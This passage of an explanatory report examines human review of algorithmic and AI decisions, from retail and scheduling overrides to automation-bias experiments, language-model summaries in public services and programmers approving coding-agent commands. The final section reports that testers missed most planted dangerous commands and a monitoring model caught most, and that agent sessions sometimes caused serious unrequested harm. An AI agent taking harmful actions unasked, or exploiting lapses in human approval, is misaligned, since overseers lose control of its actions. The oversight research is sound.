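The researchers attribute the buyers' success with new parts to their contacts at manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, its dealer handles the repairs and gets parts directly from the manufacturer, so the retailer has little sales history for those parts from which the software can learn. The manufacturer knows what dealers are ordering, and buyers talk to manufacturers constantly. The researchers learned this from interviews, but the experiment did not separate the effect of these conversations from other advantages the buyers may have had.

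In a second experiment, at a spare-parts chain, merchants applied their knowledge earlier in the process by changing the forecasts that went into the inventory software. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profits by an average of 4.92 percent compared with leaving everything to the software.

Changing an input may work better than rejecting a result because the manager corrects only what they know about. Suppose the software forecasts sales of two units of a new sensor next year, but a supplier tells the merchant that dealers are ordering far more. The merchant can raise the forecast to ten, and the software can then calculate which shops should stock the part. Unlike Wisconsin's caseworkers, who entered false ratings, the merchants could make their changes openly, so the company could later check whether the changes were right.

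The same experiment also suggests that better forecasts do not always lead to higher profits. Missing a sale of an expensive part, for example, may cost much more than stocking one cheap part too many. A company that judged merchants only by forecast accuracy could therefore discourage some of their most profitable changes.

Further evidence from retail suggests that the value of an override depends on the situation. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or much uncertainty. By contrast, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers delayed ordering when the software recommended it and rushed to order when it did not. If they had been acting on inside information, they would probably have overridden the software for particular products rather than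 resisted its timing so consistently.

In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) examines, with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, how managers can raise a shop's labour productivity by overriding software that forecasts demand and assigns shifts. In another chapter, Kwon and Raman argue that irregular schedules can match staff more closely to customer demand but also make them late or absent more often. This may help to explain why overriding the software could work. For example, a manager who knows that a cashier collects a child from school at four can avoid assigning a shift that the cashier is likely to miss.

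Staff also need different things from a schedule in different shops. In *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that no single factor explained why people left. The best predictor varied by site and could be short rests between shifts, uneven notice or unapproved requests for time off. A scheduling rule that suits one branch may therefore drive people away from another, and the branch manager may be the first to notice.

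Knowing how often managers override a schedule is not enough to judge whether their changes improve it. *AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post by the scheduling software vendor Indeavor, cites a study in which managers changed the AI-generated schedule for 84 percent of 99 million shifts. Indeavor blames poor data, which its own product is meant to fix. But managers might also have moved many shifts by a few minutes, given the best hours to their favourites or corrected real mistakes.

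### Managers with targets of their own

Good information does not help much if a manager has reasons to ignore it. The research at the large retailer also found that overrides could make forecasts worse when managers were under pressure from others or when their incentives conflicted with the company's aims.

A manager may also focus on the wrong measure without any such pressure. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the clothing chain Zara who received price recommendations from software. The managers followed the recommendations more closely when the software predicted that stock would run out. *Believing in Analytics* attributes this to managers paying more attention to inventory and sales than to revenue. A price that left some clothes unsold could look like a mistake to them even if it earned the company more.

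Amazon managers also distrusted software that recommended how many people their warehouses needed, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which retells reporting by Business Insider. They were especially distrustful when they feared that too few staff would hurt productivity in their own area. Many thought that a warehouse changed too quickly for the software to keep up, and they found "loopholes" that let them add hours.

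The managers may have been right about some shifts. But even a manager who trusted the forecast would have a reason to ask for more people, because a manager answers for missed targets in one area while the company pays for the extra hours. The overrides also seem to have made it harder for Amazon to improve the software, because the company can't find out whether the smaller team would have coped if managers always add staff.

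Discipline gives a warehouse supervisor a different kind of choice. Suppose the target is 100 items an hour and a conveyor belt breaks down for two hours of an eight-hour shift. A worker who meets the target for the other six hours picks 600 items, an average of 75 an hour over the whole shift, and the software flags the worker as slow. The supervisor's influence depends on which parts of the process they can change:

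| What the supervisor can do | Effect on the worker | What the company's records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only deliver the warning | The worker gets a warning | No override |
| Cancel the warning | The worker keeps a clean file but a low rate | One override |
| Record the breakdown as lost time | The rate becomes 100 and the flag disappears | No override |

The third supervisor has the most useful power, because using it both corrects the worker's rate and prevents the warning. But the company's override rate would not distinguish this supervisor from the first, who could do nothing. To find out how much supervisors decide, an investigator would have to check who can edit the record of lost time and how often they do it. They would also need to know whether lost time counts against the supervisor, who might then hesitate to record it.

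### Choosing the reason for a late change

American scheduling laws provide real examples of managers who influence an outcome by choosing what to record. Since 2015, several cities and one state have adopted "Fair Workweek" laws, which mainly protect hourly workers in shops and fast-food restaurants. Employers must usually announce schedules two weeks ahead and pay workers extra ("premium pay") for later changes. They generally owe no premium pay if the worker asked for the change or agreed to it in writing.

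For *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2025), Lynn, Kim and colleagues interviewed 38 people about laws that require premium pay for some late schedule changes, and about the scheduling software employers use to comply with them. The interviewees were 13 workers, eight regulators, seven managers, six lawyers who represent employers and four advocates for workers. One regulator had seen systems in which managers select the reason for a late change from a list, and managers chose reasons that avoided premium pay.

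For example, a manager may send a waiter home early because the restaurant is empty. If the manager falsely records that the waiter asked to leave, the software applies the rule correctly to that record, and the waiter loses the extra pay without the manager having overridden the software, as with the Polish counsellors.

Managers attributed such behaviour to inflexible staffing limits that determined their schedules. Workers' advocates said that managers had an incentive to cut labour costs because doing so improved their performance figures and pay. Both may be true, since head office can set a tight limit and also reward managers for staying below it. The study cannot show how common false reasons are, because only seven managers were interviewed and regulators are more likely to encounter employers accused of breaking the law.

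Some managers may not know the law. One regulator pointed out that even perfect software depends on managers who know what to enter. The software may not make up for what managers don't know. Lynn and colleagues found that 32 of 38 scheduling products were advertised as helping with labour laws, but the websites did not explain how the products applied them. One manager whose workplace was covered by a Fair Workweek law had to check the schedules by hand.

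Even a manager who knows the law may find it hard to comply with during a busy shift. If a cook has to stay late, the employer may need the cook's written consent before the extra time begins. Lawyers for employers said that nobody in a fast-food kitchen would stop serving a line of customers to record that consent. Managers may instead collect it afterwards, when the cook has done the work and can no longer refuse it.

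Software design can also push workers to give up money. In one product, a worker who stayed late first saw an option to waive premium pay, and saw the option to accept it only after declining. The regulator who found this told the developers it was "cheating". Some consent forms used dense legal language, so workers who read poorly might have to ask their manager which button to press, even though the manager's own figures could depend on the answer.

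Managers make some decisions outside the software. One worker applied for a shift in the app and then went to the manager's office to ask for it in person. Fifteen people had applied before him, but the shift started in two hours and he was standing there, so the manager gave it to him, which the app would show as an ordinary approval.

Regulators look for evidence outside the scheduling system. Seattle's law requires a one-to-one conversation before an employer can rely on a worker's consent to avoid premium pay. A regulator said employers often produced a ticked box and a signature, while the workers said nobody had sat down with them. Investigators ask workers for their accounts and read text messages between staff and managers. They also compare the schedule with payroll records, which often list a different reason for the same payment.

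## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

When a caseworker or manager accepts the software's output, usually nobody knows whether they should have. Allegheny County's software fault was a rare exception, because researchers could later work out the correct scores. In an experiment, researchers can write cases with known answers, include wrong advice in some of them and count how often people follow it.

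*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would catch a system's errors. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

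| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. But the table compares wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap may come from right advice helping. Measuring the harm alone requires a baseline from people who get no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that had such a baseline. Correct advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

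### Advice from an algorithm or an expert

People also follow bad advice from other people, so these results don't show that they defer more to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

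The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

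The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

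Here, "no automation bias" means only that participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert. They could still have followed wrong predictions from both.

Dutch police officers also treated advice selectively, though the pattern did not depend on a stereotype. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Officers who do this will catch the software's errors where their intuition is sound, but will let through any error that matches a mistaken hunch.

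### Discriminatory advice on hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist advice designed to be discriminatory. To get applicants whose real performance they knew, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Germany and Italy add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decide how much of a loan to pay back (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

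Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the same countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if they picked people who had solved more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

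The professionals followed the two programs about equally, but neither very closely. Even when a program graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an early summary that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Working alone, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program they favoured men. The generic program also led them to discriminate against Italians. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a program's advice and still pass on its bias. Suppose they choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman when working alone, and in 47 with biased advice. The advice has changed only a few decisions, all in favour of men.

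Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair program to suit their own discriminatory preferences, and followed the generic program more when its advice matched those preferences. Their results seem to support a simpler explanation, that advice and personal preference affected choices separately and neither program increased the effect of preference. Professionals who said they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but to the same extent with either program or with none.

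The experiment also differs from those with planted mistakes because the discriminatory program predicted performance well. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either program. A reviewer who rejected the generic program's advice as unfair could lose money, as could a loan officer whose bonus depends on repayments.

Interviews with 13 participants suggest how they might resolve that conflict at work. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They thought they could judge an applicant's softer qualities better than a program could, and doubted it could rate an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

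### Better advice and less effort

A reviewer may also stop checking because the advice is usually good. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either accept the software's signal about a candidate or pay a cost, *C*, to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1. Before the signal, the chance that a candidate is good is *p*. The signal, *s*, runs from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and the software's precision is *a*, where 1 means useless. After seeing the signal, the recruiter puts the chance that the candidate is good at

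*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) *p* / [*s*^(*a*−1) *p* + (1−*s*)^(*a*−1) (1−*p*)].

The recruiter checks only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, so better software can lead to a worse result. Suppose half of all candidates are good, the signal is 0.8 and checking costs 0.1. If the software's precision is 2, *P* is 0.80, so the recruiter checks and gets the decision right. If the precision is 3, *P* is 0.94, so the recruiter hires without checking and is wrong about 6 times in 100.

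The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which is far from true of recruiters. Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications for a post that needed mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international maths test, so the correct assessments were known. Recruiters got either no advice or advice from a tool with a stated accuracy. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and only the last 32 counted. The table combines Dell'Acqua's estimates, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

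| Tool | Tool alone correct | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters correct | Time per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| "Bad" | about 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| "Good" | about 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| "Perfect" | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the bad tool spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than everyone else. Those with the good tool spent about as long as recruiters with no tool, so the difference may have arisen more because the bad tool made people careful than because the good one made them lazy.

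The evidence that recruiters using the bad tool also made better decisions is weaker. A gap of one percentage point between the good and bad tools could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the bad tool's advantage was about 0.2 points and borderline statistically significant. Most of that advantage came from more experienced recruiters.

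The table also shows that recruiters with the good tool would have done much better by always following its advice. They rejected its advice on about 26 of every 100 applications, but only about 15 of its recommendations were wrong, so at least 11 of those rejections were mistakes. A firm that bought the bad tool would get roughly the same accuracy, but its recruiters would need about 60 percent more time. Dell'Acqua suggests designing tools that keep people engaged, which is a better option than making the advice worse.

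### When a person and a system do worse than one of them

Dell'Acqua's recruiters did better with the good tool than without it, but worse than the tool alone. This pattern is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

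They found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An earlier review by Hemmer and colleagues had a similar result. Of the 53 articles it found that measured the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, only 16 showed the person with the algorithm doing best.

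Combining the person and the AI outperformed both when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The person had the final say in more than 95 percent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI's advice.

The same experimenters ran two tasks with the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. Those classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

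We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's if we assume that their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that they kept their answer whenever it matched the AI's.

| Per 100 cases | Hotel reviews | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 40 | 59 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 22 |
| Only the AI right | 33 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Right together | 69 | 90 |

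In 48 of the hotel review cases, either the person or the AI was right, but not both. To reach 69 correct answers overall, people must have chosen the right side in 29 of these cases, fewer than the 33 they would have got right by always siding with the AI. With birds, there were 36 such cases, and people chose correctly in 31, compared with the 22 they would have got right by always trusting themselves. People knew enough about the birds to recognise the AI's mistakes, but were poor judges of both the hotel reviews and the AI's advice.

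The results behind these averages varied a lot between experiments, and the tasks researchers choose may not resemble real work. On average, people and systems together did worse than the better of the two alone when people picked from fixed options, as most officials in this report do. They did better on open-ended tasks such as writing, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a strong system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without help from a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided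 doctors.

As systems improve, people will be less accurate than the software on more tasks, as they were with the hotel reviews. An agency may still have good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as accountability or facts the software doesn't have, but it shouldn't assume that the combination will be more accurate than the software alone.

### What helps reviewers

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, although many designers hope explanations will help people spot errors. Explanations also did not change how much the Dutch police officers trusted the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. An explanation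 that points the reviewer to a document they can open may therefore be more useful than one that lists each factor's weight, though these studies did not compare the two.

**Training and experience.** The best evidence on the effect of experience comes from the mammogram study. When the system's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still far less accurate than usual. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on a task of identifying aircraft. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Cadets differ from the public in more than their training, so a course for civil servants might not have the same effect.

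A simple warning seems to do little. The professionals in Germany and Italy who used the generic program knew that it could lead them to discriminate, but followed it as much as others followed the fair program.

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the software's advice can't copy its mistake, but may then defend that answer against good advice. The child protection teams in Douglas County, who saw the score after deciding, rarely changed their minds.

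An office could avoid this by keeping the two judgements separate and sending disagreements to a second reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer, the software and the second reviewer are each right in about 80 percent of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, the first reviewer and the software are both right in 64 and both wrong in 4. The second reviewer decides the other 32 and gets about 26 right, for a total of about 90. The office pays for 32 extra reviews, and gains less if the reviewers and the software tend to get the same cases wrong.

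Software can also be designed to give advice only where it is likely to help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had online participants make 25 hiring decisions about hypothetical applicants, with advice from differently designed algorithms. The best design was based on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than unassisted people and better than any of the algorithms alone. However, the participants were not hiring managers, and their decisions had no real consequences.

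Another option is to give the person and the software separate parts of the task. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected did this. On average, the combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments the difference could be due to chance.

Reviewers need enough time to check a decision, which Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial did not allow, but more time does not guarantee better decisions. Recruiters with the bad tool took about 60 percent longer than those with the good one and were at most slightly more accurate. The doctors with the language model spent nearly nine minutes on each case and gained almost nothing from the model. None of these experiments randomly assigned people more or less time, so they don't show how many minutes a reviewer needs for a welfare file.

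An organisation can test its own reviewers as the experimenters did, by adding cases with known errors to their normal work and correcting the errors before they affect anyone. This would show whether a reviewer who accepts nearly every recommendation is still reading them. It might also keep reviewers attentive, since the recruiters who expected more mistakes looked longer.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 39 to 78 percent. If the reviewer catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53 and 67 percent. Twenty planted errors may be enough to show that a department has a problem, but they are hardly enough to rank its staff.

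### Why an office may give different results

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that five of the experiments that found automation bias used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had little reason to care about their answers because they earn more by finishing quickly. These workers judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Some studies did find automation bias in experts doing such tasks, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

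This suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem, but expertise is probably only part of the answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference to whether people and AI did better together. The two findings are compatible because experts may catch more bad advice but also reject more good advice, as Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters seem to have done.

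The stakes are also much lower in an experiment. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of at most $20, and the professionals in Germany and Italy earned about €4 to €6 from their choices. A caseworker who might leave a child in danger has more reason to be careful, but also more reason to fear blame. No supervisor in these experiments counted overrides or asked for a written justification. The Polish counsellors who noticed wrong profiles and left them in place might well have corrected them in an experiment like these.

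Real reviewers are probably worse at catching errors than participants in experiments because of their caseload. An experiment lasts perhaps an hour, while a caseworker reads similar files all year. Errors are also common in experiments. The system was wrong on 12 of the 40 later mammograms that the radiologists read. If a deployed system is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer may go for days without finding an error, and Bainbridge's work on monitoring machines suggests that their attention will not last.

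Most experiments test people alone, but colleagues could help or hinder a reviewer. A colleague may notice an error the reviewer missed, or teach a newcomer that nobody overrides the system. The interviews in Germany and Italy suggest that employees would follow company norms even against their own sense of fairness.

Perhaps the most important difference is what the reviewer can find out. The professionals in Germany and Italy saw only the short list of facts about each applicant that the generic program used, so they could weigh those facts differently but not add to them. The child protection workers had facts that their tool lacked. The bail judges did too, but most of them seem to have misread those facts. To learn whether its own reviewers would use such facts to catch errors, an agency would need to plant errors that show up only in the case file, during an ordinary week with an ordinary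 caseload.

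## People who check the work of language models and AI agents

In most of those experiments, reviewers checked a grade or a recommendation against a short list of facts. Public offices have begun to use language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and produce new text in response to an instruction. Staff in these offices may have to check a summary of an interview or a whole draft ruling.

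Nobody can read the rule that a language model follows. After a court made the Polish scoring rule public, anyone could work out a profile by hand, but staff who use a language model can at best read the instruction it receives, which may be two sentences long. The rest of the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the developer adjusted during training, and even the developer cannot turn them into a list of rules.

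Mistakes in a text are also harder to spot than mistakes in a score. A risk score of 1 looks odd next to a thick file, but a summary reads just as smoothly when it gets a fact wrong or leaves one out. To be sure that a summary of a 50-page interview omits nothing important, a reviewer has to read all 50 pages, which is the work the office wanted to avoid.

### Case notes at a Canadian child protection agency

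A large Canadian child protection agency worried that some families stayed under its supervision longer than they needed to. Each family has a plan that lists activities, such as a father learning to control his anger, and caseworkers write a note about every call and visit. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested whether a language model could identify which notes showed work on the plan. They used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model small enough to run on a local computer, so the files never left that computer. They ran it only on closed cases, and no caseworker relied on the results.

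The researchers had 52,748 notes on 720 families. For the main test they chose 100 families, 25 from each of four groups by length of case. The model summarised each note and then answered yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on a given activity. Moon read all 6,031 notes to label them by hand, and asked two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones. For every 100 notes, the error rates work out roughly as follows:

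| Length of case | Rightly marked relevant | Wrongly marked relevant | Relevant but missed | Rightly left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–145 days | 46 | 12 | 7 | 35 |
| 233–387 days | 52 | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| 388–840 days | 39 | 21 | 6 | 34 |

About a fifth of the notes that the model marked in the shortest cases had nothing to do with the plan, compared with about a third in the longest cases.

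The model agreed with Moon on 80 percent of the notes in the shortest cases, which sounds better than it is, because two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance was (0.804 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60, for the shortest cases, 0.40 for cases of 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 for the longest. On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

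Many errors had simple causes. If an activity mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to mark any note about safety. It also confused one parent with the other because the researchers had removed names for privacy. It missed a note about a mother's hospital stay because it did not connect the hospital's initials and the number of a mental-health form with her treatment goal. A larger model with a glossary would probably avoid some of these mistakes.

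But some notes had no agreed answer. One plan called for a mediator to settle a custody dispute, and the caseworker reluctantly mediated between the parents instead. A manager could consider this irrelevant, because mediation was not the caseworker's job. But caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family, so it could also count as progress. Improving the model can't resolve this until the agency decides what it wants to count.

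Plans also go out of date in long cases. A plan may call for better contact between a parent and child, but then the parent is put under house arrest and cannot visit. Moon and colleagues note that the model did worst in complex cases, where caseworkers would most want help. Complex cases are also the hardest to check. The 25 longest files in the test averaged about 124 notes each, or roughly 30,000 words, which would take about two hours to read.

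The researchers recommend teaching managers and front-line staff to evaluate such tools and having them agree on what the tools should look for. Staff would also need to know which errors are common, because a caseworker could not tell from overall accuracy that a two-year-old case needs more care than a new one. The agency's staff suggested using the model instead to look for signs that the notes had drifted from the plan, and to prompt the caseworker to reconsider the plan. This may be safer, since a false alarm would only lead the caseworker to review the plan unnecessarily, but nobody has tested it.

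### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two language model tools that the department piloted on live cases between May and December 2024. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, and the other searches the department's information on conditions in other countries.

Caseworkers given the summaries took 23 minutes less to review a transcript than a comparison group, or 32 percent less time. That implies a review took about 49 minutes instead of about 72, so they seem to have still read much of the transcript. The search tool cut 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the department warns that the pilots were small.

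Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, so we cannot tell from the pilot whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' time. If the department dropped this check and the tool stayed the same, then for about 9 in 100 applicants, the person deciding their claim would see a faulty summary.

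Quality checks on a sample of decisions found no clear difference between caseworkers with and without the summaries, and none of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision. These findings are reassuring only about summaries that somebody else had already checked. People may also not notice when a summary influences them. Suppose an applicant says on page 9 that the police arrested her brother, and on page 38 that they came back for her. A caseworker whose summary omits the second visit may reject the claim and sincerely say that the summary did not influence the decision.

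The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered a survey. Of these, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. Twenty-three percent, or about six people, were not fully confident in it.

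The search tool gave references, and caseworkers still had to open the full country document. Seventy-nine percent of respondents were confident that the tool represented the document accurately, and 5 percent were not. The search and summary tools do different jobs, so the references may not explain the difference in confidence between them. A smaller share of respondents wanted to keep using the search tool (54 percent) than the summaries (65 percent), even though the search tool's answers could be checked.

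In April 2026, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools go beyond organising existing sources and write new text for the caseworker to consider. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker may make every decision and still depend on a model's choice of facts.

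English social workers have a similar problem with tools that record a meeting and write it up. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, studied 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) describes checks that took from minutes to hours. A social worker who attended the meeting can at least compare the notes with what they remember, but their memory fades if they leave the check until the end of the week. Survey research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School suggests that the public is fairly happy with such tools provided a person checks the output, though people who accept them on that condition may expect the check to take more than two minutes.

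### Draft rulings in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency uses a Google model to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing on each appeal. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described the plan shortly before the launch in 2026. Under that plan, the model reviews the evidence, testimony and law and writes a ruling, which takes effect only if the referee signs it.

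The agency says the model needs about five minutes to write up an appeal, while a referee needs between ten minutes and several hours. But the referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes. The model therefore saves the referee no time on a simple appeal, but at least two and a half hours on one that takes three hours to write up, if half an hour is enough to check the documents, the law and the reasoning. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argued that the tool can save the time Nevada hopes for only if the review is "very cursory". That may be too pessimistic, because a referee who held the hearing already knows the case, unlike Cigna's doctors, who knew nothing about the patients whose claims they denied.

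In tests on old appeals, the model sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The agency's director says the agency has fixed both problems. The contract requires the model to reach decisions that state workers judge correct in 90 percent of cases, so up to 100 of every 1,000 drafts could be wrong. If referees caught 60 of those, 40 wrong rulings would still go out. It would help to know how often state workers judge referees' own rulings correct, because that rate could be above or below 90 percent.

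Under the 2024 plan, referees could edit a draft and send feedback for the agency to investigate, according to Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). This should leave a record of their disagreements, but no figures seem to be public yet on how often referees change the drafts. Referees may make fewer edits if they have to explain each one, as seems to have happened with the Polish counsellors. In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, a columnist expects referees who keep rejecting drafts to become "the bottleneck", which is plausible but not yet based on evidence from Nevada.

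### Programmers who approve an agent's actions

Much better figures exist for programmers who review the actions of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and many of their agents request permission before acting. A busy programmer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, and the software logs every answer.

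Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive user might accept nearly all of them. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task, when they were deciding on the whole job instead of a single step.

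To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and give them programming work in a test environment. Partway through, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a second model whose only job was to block dangerous actions. Its published totals give this breakdown:

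| | Second model blocked it | Second model allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and the model caught 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the model did alone.

Developers call this problem approval fatigue, and the results partly support the name. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. But they missed about five in six even at the start, so tiredness cannot be the main explanation. They may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs, or may have expected a test environment to be safe. A programmer working on a company's live database would probably be more careful, but that extra care might not last through 50 requests in a day.

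Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those that the second model checked. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose between the two methods and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want fewer interruptions.

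Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half the users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off entirely. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the same habits among users of Codex, OpenAI's rival agent. They conclude that requiring constant approval harms security because it drives people to settings with no checks at all.

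### Limits, second models and samples

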